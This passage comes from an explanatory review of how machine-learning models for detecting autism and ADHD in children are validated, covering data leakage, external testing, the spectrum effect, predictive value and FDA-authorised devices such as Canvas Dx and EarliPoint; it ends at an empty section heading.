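When few children in a dataset have the disorder, researchers may balance the groups by copying the rarer cases or by creating artificial ones that blend the data of similar children. They may also augment the data, for example by adding slightly altered versions of each recording. Both methods can help a model learn, but only if researchers apply them after setting the test children aside.

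In a dataset of 10 autistic children and 90 others, copying each autistic child's row eight times gives 90 autistic rows. If a random fifth of all the rows then go into the test set, almost every autistic row in it will have an identical copy in the training data. A model that had only memorised the ten children would appear to have a sensitivity of nearly 100%. About half the test rows would also be from autistic children, instead of a tenth, so the positive predictive value measured on them would not apply to the original group.

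When Rosenblatt and colleagues duplicated 20% of participants before splitting the data into training and test sets, the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems rose by 0.28 from near zero.

De Giacomo and colleagues describe a near-infrared study of 47 children that made its dataset five times larger by adding random noise to the recordings. They credit this with making the model more reliable. It may have done so, but the study still had only 47 children, and its measured accuracy would have been inflated if versions of the same recording were in both the training and test groups. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the children into the two groups first, then balancing or augmenting only the training data.

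### Nested cross-validation and splitting by child

Researchers with small datasets can still choose features and compare settings without spoiling the test. Nested cross-validation does this with one round of cross-validation inside another. In the invented study of 100 children, it would work like this:

1. Divide the children into five groups of 20 and set one group aside. If there are several recordings of a child, keep them all in the same group.
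2. Divide the other 80 children into four groups of 20. For each candidate setting, train on three groups and score the fourth, until each group has had its turn. Repeat the feature selection and any balancing every time, using only the 60 training children.
3. Pick the setting with the best average score, select features again from all 80 children and retrain the model on them.
4. Score the 20 children from step 1 once.
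5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for the other four groups, and calculate accuracy only from the scores in step 4.

With 20 candidate settings, this means training 400 models (20 × 4 × 5) for the comparisons and five more for the final scores. The winning score in step 2 is still inflated by luck, but it is not reported. The five rounds may choose different settings or features, so the result measures the whole procedure rather than one particular model. The clinic would run the procedure once more on all 100 children to get a model it could use.

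In Vabalas and colleagues' simulations with noise, nested cross-validation correctly gave an accuracy of about 50%, or chance, at every sample size. *Machine Learning to Study Social Interaction Difficulties in ASD* recommends it because most machine-learning studies of autism had used only simple cross-validation. Computing time is a poor reason to leave it out, since Ubaida and colleagues' nested analysis of 871 people, which held out one hospital at a time, took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

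Nested cross-validation and splitting by child solve different problems, so a study with many recordings per child needs both:

| Fault | Does nested cross-validation prevent it? | Does splitting by child prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the luckiest setting | Yes | No |
| Choosing features on all the data | Yes, if each round repeats the selection | No |
| Segments of one child on both sides | No | Yes |
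| Copies made before the split | Yes, if each round makes its own copies | Only if every copy stays with the original child |
| Too few children | No | No |
| Labels calculated from the inputs | No | No |
| Groups recorded under different conditions | No | No |

Splitting the data by child also requires identifying each child correctly. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* describes a dataset that reused identification numbers across diagnostic folders, so the researchers had to combine the number with the diagnosis to identify each person.

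Neither method protects against repeated attempts on the same data. A team can run a nested analysis, dislike the result, change the procedure and run it again. Separate teams can collectively do the same thing without intending to. Seven of the near-infrared studies in De Giacomo and colleagues' review appear to use the same 25 autistic and 22 typically developing children, with accuracies from 92.2% to 97.8%. Even if each team tested its model correctly, later teams knew which methods had worked on those 47 children. The models would have to be tested on new children to measure how much of that success was luck.

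### How common the faults are

Exact counts of leakage are rare because papers often leave out the details needed to detect it. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a review of brain-imaging studies in which 10 of 57 may have leaked information by simplifying the data before splitting them. They also cite a survey that found leakage in 329 papers across 17 scientific fields.

Some studies skip the separate test. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* (Costa, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies from 2022 and 2023 that predicted mental health problems. Five reported no test on separate people or observations, and only four used external data. Of the 52 childhood ADHD studies that Sun, Cai and colleagues reviewed, 11 did not report how they validated their models.

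Reviews that use the PROBAST checklist look for more kinds of fault. The checklist has 20 questions, nine of them about the analysis, according to *Meta-analysis of AI posture recognition for work-related musculoskeletal disorders prevention*, a review from another field. A single "no" or "probably no" can lead reviewers to rate a whole study as at high risk of bias.

Almost all psychiatric prediction research does badly by this standard. *Prediction models for child and adolescent mental health* (Senior, Fanshawe et al., 2021) rated only two of 100 studies as having a low risk of bias. Most of these studies aimed to forecast later outcomes, such as a diagnosis, self-harm or violence, not to detect an existing disorder. Only 16 of the 52 that developed a new model had at least ten cases for each candidate variable, and Senior and colleagues note that machine-learning methods may need more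 than 200 per variable.

Brain-imaging models for psychiatric diagnosis do little better. Of 555 such models published up to March 2022, reviewers rated 461 (83%) at high risk of bias, and about 72% had too small a sample. None had been checked for calibration, which means testing whether scores match outcomes. For example, about 30% of children with a score of 0.3 should have the disorder.

These ratings do not show how much any particular result is inflated. A study that fails only on sample size can get the same rating as one that splits its segments at random, though the first may report an accuracy close to the truth and the second may overstate its accuracy by more than 20 points. The re-analyses are a better guide to the size of the error, but they cover only a few datasets.

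### Reporting guidelines

Three recent guidelines are meant to make such faults visible. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. Authors who follow it explain how they chose the sample size, divided the data, selected features, tuned settings and handled missing data and unequal groups. They also report calibration and say whether others can obtain the data and code.

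STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Authors who follow it describe how they recruited participants, where the data came from, which model version and threshold they tested, and how the results compare with the reference standard.

People judging a finished study can use PROBAST+AI to rate a model's development separately from its testing, which is useful because a team can build a model badly and still test it fairly. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence*, an example from outside psychiatry, rated the testing as high risk in 13 of 28 studies and unclear in another 13, so poor reporting was as much of an obstacle as poor methods. *Magnetic resonance imaging-based artificial intelligence in identifying imaging phenotypes*, which covers models for a facial nerve disorder, raised concerns including small test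 groups and leakage.

Researchers can follow the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline in full and still produce an unsound study, for example by splitting segments at random. Reporting the random split at least lets readers know to discount the result, which they cannot do if the paper mentions only "tenfold cross-validation".

There seems to be no direct evidence on compliance with the AI versions for childhood disorders, but compliance with the original 2015 TRIPOD checklist was poor. Senior and colleagues found that 17 of their 100 studies fully described the sample, and half explained how they handled missing data. Of the 52 studies with a new model, 15 described all their modelling methods and 27 published the full model. Tornero-Costa and colleagues found that researchers seldom explained properly how they tuned their models and mostly kept their data and models private, so nobody else could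 re-run the analysis with a stricter split.

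## Performance in new places and groups

Even if a study avoids all of these faults, its model can still perform badly at another hospital, which may see different children, use different equipment or diagnose autism differently.

Some differences change the model's inputs. A camera with a lower frame rate alters measurements of head movement, and parents may read a translated question about pretend play more narrowly than intended. Other differences change the diagnoses researchers use to score the model. Where clinicians diagnose autism late, as in Laredo, a correct flag for a four-year-old is more likely to be counted as a false alarm. Diagnostic habits also change over time. ADHD diagnoses have become more common in the United States since 2019, so a model trained on records from that year may reflect a narrower idea of ADHD than clinicians now use.

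Sometimes a model still ranks the new children well, but its scores are all too high or too low. The model trained on Thabtah's toddler data, for example, flagged too many of the Polish toddlers at the threshold that Sollis and colleagues tried. A different threshold can help in such cases, but not if the model ranks the children poorly.

### The spectrum effect

Accuracy can fall even if the model, the equipment and the quality of the diagnoses all stay the same, because some children are harder to classify than others. Researchers call this the spectrum effect. Suppose a model flags a fixed share of each kind of child, and two teams test it on different mixtures of 200 children:

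| Kind of child | Share flagged | Children in a research study | Children in a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious autism | 90% | 100 | 40 |
| Subtler autism | 75% | 0 | 60 |
| Typically developing | 5% | 100 | 20 |
| ADHD | 30% | 0 | 40 |
| Language delay | 35% | 0 | 40 |

The research team finds that the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In the clinic, the model flags 81 of 100 autistic children and 27 of 100 other children, so its sensitivity falls to 81% and its specificity to 73%. Accuracy falls from 92.5% to 77%, and the diagnostic odds ratio from 171 to 11.5.

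Studies that made both comparisons in real children found smaller drops. In the tablet study by Perochon and colleagues, the AUC was 0.07 lower against children with a developmental or language delay than against neurotypical children. Briend, David and colleagues (2023), in *Voice acoustics allow classifying autism spectrum disorder with high accuracy*, analysed children's voices at a French hospital. Their comparison group included neurotypical children and children with developmental language disorder or cochlear implants. *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism* describes what appears to be the same study, in which children repeated made-up words. Accuracy was 91% against typically developing children and 85% against a mixed group. If the mixed group included the typically developing children, as the description of the comparison group suggests,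 accuracy for the other children was probably lower than 85%.

Some evidence suggests that voice could help separate autism from ADHD. In *Overlap and Differences of Autism and ADHD*, autism was associated with a higher, louder, breathier and more variable voice after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and IQ. Neither the inattentive nor the hyperactive form of ADHD was associated with any of the voice measures. But the effect sizes for autism were only about 0.08 to 0.13, probably far too small to classify individual children by voice alone.

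For ADHD, the harder comparison is mostly untested, because so few studies include children with other conditions.

### Five external tests of autism models

In the meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, externally validated models looked better than the rest, even though external validation should reveal these problems. Their pooled sensitivity was higher than that of models tested by cross-validation (94.0% versus 88.8%), and their specificity was a little lower. The choice of threshold cannot explain the whole difference, because their diagnostic odds ratio was also higher (about 93 versus 60).

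Only five studies lie behind the external figures:

| Study | Test data | Autistic / not | Share autistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duda and colleagues, 2014 | ADOS score sheets | 789 / 18 | 97.8% |
| Kosmicki and colleagues, 2015 | ADOS score sheets | 1,924 / 214 | 90.0% |
| Tariq and colleagues, 2018 | Home videos | 33 / 33 | 50.0% |
| Megerian and colleagues, 2022 | Trial of a diagnostic device | 64 / 71 | 47.4% |
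| Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2024 | Medical and background questions | 10,476 / 1,460 | 87.8% |

The first two studies drew on the same ADOS archives, so they may include many of the same children. Wall's group had trained the eight-item tree on score sheets from one of those archives, although the children in the later test may have been new. The figure from Kosmicki and colleagues appears to measure agreement with the ADOS formula rather than with clinicians' diagnoses.

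Rajagopalan and colleagues trained their model on data from the SPARK project and tested it on volunteers who joined the project later. Many of the 1,460 people without autism were probably relatives of autistic participants. The test provides some evidence about whether the model stays accurate over time, but very little about how it would perform among toddlers at a routine check-up.

Without these three studies, the external evidence comes from 201 children. Of these, 135 were in the device trial, which 425 children completed, but the device gave the other 290 no definite answer. The tests are also less independent of one another than "external" implies, because three came from Wall's research group and a fourth tested a device made by Cognoa, the company he founded.

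Because there are so few studies, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in external validation is wide (84.8% to 97.8%) and overlaps heavily with the interval for cross-validation (82.0% to 93.2%). The difference between validation methods was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two groups of studies tested different models on different kinds of data.

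#### The same model on old and new data

Following one model from its original data to new data is more informative. Onyango and colleagues report that the AUC of the SPARK model fell from 0.895 in development to 0.790 in independent validation within the same country and project. When comparing a person who had the outcome with one who did not, the model therefore ranked about one in five pairs wrongly, up from about one in ten.

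Performance dropped less for the home-video models. In *Mobile detection of autism through machine learning on home video*, the 2018 study in the table, untrained raters watched short videos and answered questions about the child's behaviour, and models turned the answers into a score. The best model had an AUC of 0.92 on the first 162 videos and 0.89 on 66 new ones assessed by different raters. A second model fell from 0.93 to 0.86. All the children either already had a diagnosis or were known to be developing typically, so neither set included the uncertain cases that clinics see.

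*Early diagnostic value of home video-based machine learning in autism spectrum disorder*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Jin and colleagues, pooled a larger set of home-video studies, with similar results. According to Wang and colleagues, both sensitivity and specificity were lower in validation cohorts than in cross-validation. Because all of these studies used home videos, the comparison is fairer than one between, say, ADOS score sheets and EEG. It is better evidence of how a model performs on new children than the five mixed studies are.

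*A naturalistic, non-invasive method for capturing biometric data during autism evaluations* reports another example from several countries. The researchers analysed faces, gaze and voices in recordings of ADOS sessions with children aged 2 to 12, and the comparison group included children with other clinical conditions. In cross-validation, sensitivity and specificity were both 77.8%. In a held-out group of children, sensitivity fell to 62.3% while specificity rose to 81.4%. Some of the lost sensitivity therefore came from scores that were too low for the threshold. But a better threshold would probably not recover all of it, because balanced accuracy also fell, from 78% to 72%.

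### From the United States to Bangladesh and back

*Detecting Developmental Delay and Autism Through Machine Learning Models Using Home Videos* (Tariq, Fleming and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest drop in performance, in a study that moved models between two countries. The researchers collected 159 short videos of young children through a children's hospital in Dhaka. Of the children, 55 had autism, 50 had a speech or language condition and 54 were developing typically. Nine raters in the United States, who had no clinical training and did not speak Bengali, answered 31 multiple-choice questions about the children's behaviour.

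The researchers then trained one logistic regression on answers about the Bangladeshi videos and another on answers about 162 American videos. They tested each on a fifth of the videos from the same country, which they had held back, and on the videos from the other country:

| Training videos | Result in the same country | Result in the other country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 94.2% | about 54% |
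| Bangladesh | 84.4% | 72.5% |

The paper describes the 94.2% and 54% as accuracies, though they may be AUCs, since no whole number of correct answers out of 32 or 33 videos comes to 94.2%. Either way, the American model was nearly useless in Bangladesh, because guessing would give an AUC of 50%, and always answering "no autism" would have been right for 65% of the Bangladeshi children. If the Bangladeshi model's 72.5% in the United States is an accuracy, it barely beats always answering "autism", which would have been right for 71.6% of the American children.

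The American and Bangladeshi samples differed in several ways, so the drop cannot confidently be attributed to culture. The American comparison group consisted only of typically developing children, while almost half of the Bangladeshi one had a speech or language condition. This spectrum effect could account for part of the drop. The raters could also understand what the American children were saying, but not the Bangladeshi children. Models trained on the American videos relied more on repetitive speech and social participation, while those trained on the Bangladeshi videos relied more on eye contact, which a rater can judge without knowing the language. Tariq and colleagues expect that raters who share the children's language and background would do better, but they did not test this.

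The Bangladeshi groups also differed in family income. Of the autistic children's families, 96% had an income above 30,000 taka (about $360 at the time), compared with 26% of the typically developing children's families. If wealthier parents play with their children differently, or if signs of wealth in a video influenced the raters, a model could have learned some of that difference, and its accuracy in Dhaka would then be overstated.

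Tariq and colleagues also tested older models that Wall's group had trained on American clinical score sheets. The best had an AUC of 0.75 on the Bangladeshi videos, down from 0.92 on the American ones. This is a sizeable drop, but the models' results were still informative. The models used a handful of behaviours chosen from thousands of clinical records, so they may have depended less on the quirks of 162 videos.

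### Differences between groups of children

A model can work well on average in a new place and still perform poorly for one group there. The clearest sign of this is that the tablet app had a higher rate of false alarms among neurotypical Black children than among white children, though the study included few Black children. The app's AUC was almost the same for girls and boys.

Even that reassuring result depends on only about 11 autistic girls. If a model flagged nine of 11 girls, its sensitivity would be 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 95%. A study would need roughly 200 autistic girls and 200 autistic boys to have a good chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 90%. Only six of the 26 studies in Wang and colleagues' review analysed at least 400 autistic participants, and boys greatly outnumber girls in most autism samples.

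Results vary with children's age in some studies. *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism* reports that the best home-video model had a specificity of 77.4% overall, while the highest specificity in that study, 90%, came from restricting the sample to children aged four to six. Many toddlers without autism have few words and limited pretend play, so these behaviours are less informative at two than at five. Eye-tracking results also varied with age and with what researchers showed the children, according to EMJ's *AI Uses Eye-Tracking Technology to Diagnose Autism*, a report on a 2026 meta-analysis.

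Reviewers can rarely examine this further because the original studies do not report the necessary figures. In their review of social behaviour, Sun and colleagues had too few data to examine whether age, ethnicity or IQ affected accuracy. Language and country usually vary together, as they did in the Bangladeshi study, so their effects are hard to separate.

Co-occurring conditions have received even less attention. Aikat and colleagues' results suggest that ADHD may not interfere much with the tablet app's measurements of autism, but they did not calculate sensitivity separately for autistic children with and without ADHD. Anxiety and intellectual disability could also affect results, because an anxious child may avoid a stranger's eyes and a child with an intellectual disability may not understand a task used to measure social interest.

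There seem to be no good measurements of how accuracy in detecting ADHD differs by sex or ethnicity, but the ADHD-200 data show how a gap between boys and girls could arise. About 46% of the boys and young men in the training data had ADHD, compared with about 21% of the girls and young women. A model that is given each person's sex can improve its overall accuracy by scoring girls lower. If it applied the full difference, a girl would score about 0.23 where a boy with the same other answers would score 0.50. At a threshold of 0.3, the model would flag only the boy. Removing sex from the inputs would not necessarily solve this, because other inputs, such as hyperactivity, can also differ between boys and girls. Where clinics have missed girls with ADHD, the training labels wrongly record those girls as not having it, which makes the problem worse.

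### Recalibration

The easiest remedy is to correct the model's scores without changing its weights. In the invented study, 40% of the children had autism. Suppose another clinic uses the same model on a group in which only 10% do, and that the autistic and non-autistic children each resemble their counterparts in the original study. The odds of autism in the new group are 0.1/0.9 instead of 0.4/0.6, which is one-sixth as high, so the clinic subtracts ln(6) = 1.79 from the constant *b*. A child who would have scored 0.50 now scores 0.14, which is the right probability for that child in the new group.

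If more than the prevalence has changed, researchers can estimate the correction from local children with known diagnoses. They fit a small logistic regression with two numbers, one that moves all the scores up or down and one that spreads them out or pulls them together:

new log-odds = *c* + *d* × old log-odds

Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it needs data from far fewer children than training a new model does. It keeps the children in the same order as long as *d* is positive, so it does not change the AUC. It could help the model that flagged too many Polish toddlers, but it could not raise the American video model's 54% in Bangladesh if that figure was an AUC.

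There is little evidence of how well recalibration has worked in models that detect childhood disorders, partly because researchers rarely check a model's calibration.

### Retraining with local data

Retraining can also change the ranking. On Bangladeshi children, the model trained on American videos scored about 54%, while the one trained on Bangladeshi videos scored 84.4%. The second figure comes from only about 32 held-back videos, and the differences in family income may have inflated it.

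Tariq and colleagues also built a two-step system from the local videos. The first step separated typically developing children from those with any condition, and the second separated autism from speech and language conditions. They trained a separate random forest for each rater and gave more weight to the raters whose models were more accurate, because one rater might be better at judging eye contact and another at judging language.

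Both steps had a sensitivity of 76%. The first had a specificity of 58%, so it flagged about two in five typically developing children. The second had a specificity of 77%, but this varied so much between the three rounds of testing (a standard deviation of 24 points) that the average is not very informative. Local data made the models more useful in Dhaka, but they were still not accurate enough to sort children reliably.

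### Training on several sites

Researchers can also include many places in the training data, so that a model is less likely to rely on one clinic's practices. Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*. They further trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can process video, on 400 videos from an American study, YouTube and Bangladesh, using clinicians' ratings of 30 behaviours as the labels. They then tested it on 99 other children from the same three sources, 49 of them autistic.

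When asked for a direct yes-or-no answer, the original Gemini model identified 16 of the 49 autistic children and wrongly flagged six of the 50 others. After the extra training, it identified 31 and wrongly flagged ten. Accuracy rose to 77% (95% confidence interval 68% to 85%), with an AUC of 0.86, when the model only rated the behaviours and a separate random forest turned the ratings into an answer. The same random forest did about equally well with clinicians' ratings, so accuracy may be limited more by what a minute or two of video can reveal than by the AI's ability to rate it.

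Two features of the test make the 77% result look better than it would in a clinic. The researchers left out the full collection's 144 videos of children in neither the autistic nor the neurotypical group. The share of autistic children also differed between sources, so answering "autism" for every American video and "no autism" for all the others would have been right 62% of the time. Honarmand and colleagues report one combined result for the three sources, so it is unclear whether the model works equally well in each.

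A stricter method is to train on all the sites but one, test on the site left out, and repeat until each site has been left out once. With the three video sources, for example, one round would train on the American and YouTube videos and test on the Bangladeshi ones. Ubaida and colleagues tested their corrected brain-scan model this way, and its balanced accuracy was about 63%. Entries in the ADHD-200 competition also did worse at new sites than at sites that had contributed training data, even though the models were trained on scans from several hospitals.

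Data from many sites can also make accuracy estimates more realistic without improving the model. *Automated AI based identification of autism spectrum disorder from home videos* (2025) used recordings of 510 children from nine South Korean hospitals. Each video lasted less than a minute and showed the child responding to their name, imitating an adult or playing with a ball. Accuracy was 75%, well below what many small studies report, even though all 257 comparison children were typically developing.

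### Testing before use

Even with these remedies, clinics still need to test a model on local children before relying on it. If the true sensitivity is about 80%, a clinic needs about 60 autistic children to measure it to within ten percentage points, and about 250 to measure it to within five. A specialist clinic where 40% of referred children have autism could find 60 among 150 referrals. In general screening, where about 3% of children have autism, researchers would have to test and follow up nearly 2,000. A separate estimate for girls, or for children who speak a minority language, would need about 60 autistic children from that group.

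A local test also goes out of date, because families and diagnostic habits change and the software may too. Honarmand and colleagues point out that Google could update the model behind their system without announcing it. A clinic using such a system would have to repeat its test after every update, and might not know one had happened.

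## Clinical use: predictive value, authorised devices and harms

A clinic that has tested a model on local children knows the model's sensitivity and specificity for that group. Parents of a child the model has flagged want to know how likely the child is to have autism, which depends on who is tested as well as on the model.

### What a flag means

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged children who have the disorder:

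positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence here means the share of tested children who have the disorder. Suppose a health service screens 10,000 children, one in 31 of whom is autistic, using a model that has a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 84.1%. Both percentages are pooled figures that Wang and colleagues found after removing overlapping datasets.

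| | Autism | No autism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 281 | 1,539 | 1,820 |
| **Cleared** | 42 | 8,138 | 8,180 |
| **Total** | 323 | 9,677 | 10,000 |

Only 281 of the 1,820 flags are right, or 15%. For every autistic child it finds, the model flags five or six others. The same model looks very different in a clinic where autism is common:

| Share of tested children with autism | Flagged children who have autism | Cleared children who have autism |
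|---|---|---|
| 1 in 31 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 38% | 1.7% |
| 29% | 69% | 6% |
| 50% | 85% | 13% |

In a clinic where half the children are autistic, about one in eight of those who test negative has autism (last column), so a negative result cannot rule it out.

A flag from this model multiplies the odds of autism by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.870 / 0.159 = 5.5. If one in 31 children has autism, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 30 to 5.5 to 30, a probability of about 15%. If half of the children have autism, the probability after a flag is 85%. At the one-in-31 rate, a child also flagged by a second, equally accurate test would have about a 50% chance of having autism, provided the two tests' errors were unrelated. Real tests often share their errors because a language delay, for example, can affect both a questionnaire and a video.

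These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in every group, which the spectrum effect makes unlikely. Typically developing children are easier to rule out than children in a specialist clinic, so general screening might produce fewer than 1,539 false alarms. But autistic children who haven't yet been noticed may be harder to detect.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold of the invented study's model from 0.5 to 0.3 would identify 40 more autistic children among the 10,000 screened, but it would also wrongly flag about 1,450 more non-autistic children, or about 36 for each additional autistic child identified. In a clinic with 50 autistic and 50 non-autistic children, the same change would identify about six more autistic children and wrongly flag seven or eight more non-autistic children.

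Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If a nurse follows up with a ten-minute call to the family, 36 calls may be acceptable to find one more child. If every flagged child joins a year-long queue for a specialist, the false alarms also make autistic children wait longer.

A developer can also set two thresholds and give no answer for children who score between them, which researchers call abstention. Moving the thresholds further apart usually makes the remaining answers more accurate, but fewer children get one. The accuracy of a device that abstains is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of children received an answer.

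### Screening questionnaires and parents' concerns

At the 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity from the meta-analysis that Amit and colleagues cite, the M-CHAT, the parent questionnaire for toddlers, would find 129 of the 323 autistic children and wrongly flag 484 others, so 21% of its flags would be correct. The model above would find more than twice as many autistic children, with about three times as many false alarms. Much of this difference could come from the choice of threshold, since the Israeli clinic-records model was only slightly more sensitive than the M-CHAT at the same specificity.

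A better test would also solve only part of the problem, because clinicians often don't act on positive results. Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*, cite a cohort of over 20,000 children in which a common screening tool missed 278 of the 454 later diagnosed with autism. They also cite evidence that US primary care clinicians neither diagnose nor refer about 60% of children who screen positive.

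Some doctors first check for behaviour problems in an even simpler way, by asking whether the parents are worried. Canadian guidelines advise doctors to do this from the 24-month check-up until age five, and to screen only the children whose parents have concerns. *Evaluating Screening Guidelines for Disruptive Behavior Problems in Children* (Wells and Baillargeon, 2025) reviewed 53 studies for evidence that this works, but only one met the review's criteria. In that study, parents' concerns agreed with a standard measure with a kappa of 0.53 for the absence of behaviour problems and 0.26 for their presence. Wells and Baillargeon conclude that parents' concerns alone may not be accurate enough to decide whom to screen.

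The two autism devices described below also have this limitation. Both are for children a parent, carer or clinician is already concerned about, so they cannot help a child nobody is worried about.

### Canvas Dx

Canvas Dx, made by Cognoa, was the first device authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help diagnose autism in primary care. It is for children aged 18 to 72 months, and it works like this:

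1. A parent answers a questionnaire on a phone, which takes about five minutes.
2. The parent uploads two short home videos of the child. Trained analysts watch them and answer questions about the child's behaviour.
3. The child's doctor answers another set of questions, which takes about ten minutes.
4. A model made of boosted trees combines all the answers and gives a result of positive, negative or indeterminate.

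People still do all the observing, and the model only weighs their answers.

Megerian and colleagues, some of whom worked for Cognoa, tested the device in six US states. They enrolled 711 children with suspected developmental delay, but only 425 completed the study, partly because the pandemic closed nine of the 14 sites. A specialist assessed each child, and at least one other specialist reviewed the diagnosis. Most of the children without autism had another condition, often a language disorder or ADHD, which made this a harder and more realistic test than most.

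| Device result | Autism | Another condition | Neurotypical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| **Indeterminate** | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| **Negative** | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| **Total** | 122 | 263 | 40 | 425 |

The published sensitivity is 98.4% (63 of 64) and the specificity is 78.9% (56 of 71), but both figures cover only the 135 children, out of 425, who got a definite result. Across all 425, the device correctly identified 52% of the children with autism (63 of 122) and correctly ruled out autism in 18% of the others (56 of 303).

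Megerian and colleagues present these lower figures as the device's accuracy if it could not abstain. The figures understate that accuracy, because they count every missing answer as a mistake, and some forced answers would be right. They do measure how often a family gets a correct answer.

In the trial, 80.8% of the device's positive results and 98.3% of its negative results were correct. Cognoa had agreed with the FDA on minimums of 65% and 85%, and the device's developers chose thresholds that met them in cross-validation. But the trial percentages, too, depend on how common autism is among the children tested. If the prevalence were 10% rather than the trial's 29%, and the device flagged the same proportions of children with and without autism as it did in the trial, about 54% of its positive results would be correct.

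#### Children who get no answer

An indeterminate result gives a family little information. Of the 290 children who received one, 20% had autism and 91% had at least one neurodevelopmental condition. These children still need a full assessment from a specialist or a primary care clinician trained to make the diagnosis. The other 135 of the 425 children received a definite result, which was wrong in 16 cases, so the device could have spared specialists at most 135 assessments.

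Diagnosis can therefore be delayed even when the device makes no error. When the FDA announced the authorisation, it listed the lack of a result, along with false positives and false negatives, as a possible cause of misdiagnosis or delayed diagnosis.

#### Results since the trial

Cognoa has since changed the thresholds so that more children get an answer. *Digital Mental Health*, a May 2026 review of FDA-authorised psychiatric products, describes data on 254 children who used the device after it went on sale. The device gave 63% of them a definite answer, about twice the share in the trial, and 92.4% of its positive results were correct.

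The increase in the share of positive results that were correct is about what a change in prevalence would produce, although the review calls this improved performance. About 55% of these children had autism. If the device had flagged the same share of each group as in the trial, about 93% of its positive results would have been correct. Giving results for twice as many children without losing accuracy would be a real improvement. However, the specialists whose diagnoses served as the comparison used the same questionnaires and videos as the device and did not examine the children.

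Two smaller studies used Canvas Dx in ordinary care, one with primary care doctors (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025, *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*) and the other in a specialist clinic in Washington, DC (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026, *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*). The table counts all the children in each study, including those who got no answer.

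| Study | Children | Got an answer | Autistic children flagged | Other children cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megerian and colleagues | 425 | 32% | 63 of 122 | 56 of 303 |
| Sohl and colleagues | 80 | 53% | 40 of 48 | 2 of 32 |
| Resnik and colleagues | 28 | 79% | 16 of 19 | 4 of 9 |

In the primary care study, every definite answer matched the doctor's diagnosis. But 30 of the 32 children without autism got no definite answer, so the device helped confirm autism but rarely helped rule it out. In both smaller studies, the clinicians could see the device's result before they made the diagnosis, which may have increased the agreement.

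The device may change again. In an April 2025 clearance letter, the FDA (2025) approved a plan that lets Cognoa adjust the thresholds, retrain the model and add questions without a new application, provided it follows agreed testing procedures. Cognoa did no new clinical testing for this clearance. Clinics should therefore ask which version of the device a published accuracy figure applies to.

### EarliPoint

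EarliPoint, made by EarliTec Diagnostics, uses eye tracking instead of questionnaires. The child watches short videos of social scenes while a device records where they look. Software turns the recording into a result for autism and three scores that estimate social disability, verbal ability and non-verbal ability.

The main trial enrolled 500 children aged 16 to 30 months at six US sites, and 475 had complete data. The FDA's clearance summary (March 2025) gives results for all 475 and for the 335 whose diagnosis the clinicians were certain about. The last row of the table covers the other 140 children, calculated by subtracting the second group's results from the first's.

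| Children | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 475 | 71.0% (157 of 221) | 80.7% (205 of 254) |
| Clinicians certain | 335 | 78.0% (117 of 150) | 85.4% (158 of 185) |
| Clinicians not certain | 140 | 56% (40 of 71) | 68% (47 of 69) |

The device was least accurate for the children who were hardest to diagnose, and clinicians most need help with those children. About half of them had autism, and a positive result raised the probability of autism to only 65%.

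A brochure from EarliTec (2024) gives diagnostic accuracy as 78.0% and 85.4% in a study of 505 children. The other, lower pair of figures, which includes children whose diagnosis was unclear, is a better guide for a clinic because clinicians cannot know in advance whose diagnosis will be clear.

The 2025 clearance also allows any qualified clinician to use EarliPoint, which had previously been limited to specialised developmental disability centres. The clinical data stayed the same. Outside specialist centres, a smaller share of the children tested will probably have autism. If that share were 20% rather than the trial's 47%, the proportion of positive results that were correct would fall from 76% to 48%.

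In March 2026 the FDA raised the upper age limit for EarliPoint from 30 to 95 months. Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026), which reproduces the clearance documents, reports a sensitivity of 77.1% and a specificity of 78.6% for children aged 31 months and over. It also describes a new "borderline" result for children with scores close to the cut-off.

The documents give a sensitivity of 80.2% for the whole age range. This is higher than both the 71.0% for all the younger children and the 77.1% for the older ones, so it cannot be a simple combination of the two trials. The calculation may have left out borderline results or the younger children with uncertain diagnoses. EarliTec has less freedom than Cognoa to change its device, because the FDA (2026) record shows no pre-approved plan for changes.

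### Devices for other disorders

The best-known ADHD devices do not depend on machine learning in the same way. In 2013 the FDA authorised NEBA, which compares slow and fast brain rhythms in an EEG to support a clinician's assessment of children aged 6 to 17. QbTest, used in some English clinics, measures attention and movement while a child does a repetitive task on a computer. In the AQUA trial, published in 2018, clinicians who saw the QbTest report reached a decision about ADHD sooner than those who did not, with no clear change in diagnostic accuracy.

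There seem to be no authorised AI devices for diagnosing conduct disorder, or anxiety or depression in children.

### Device rules

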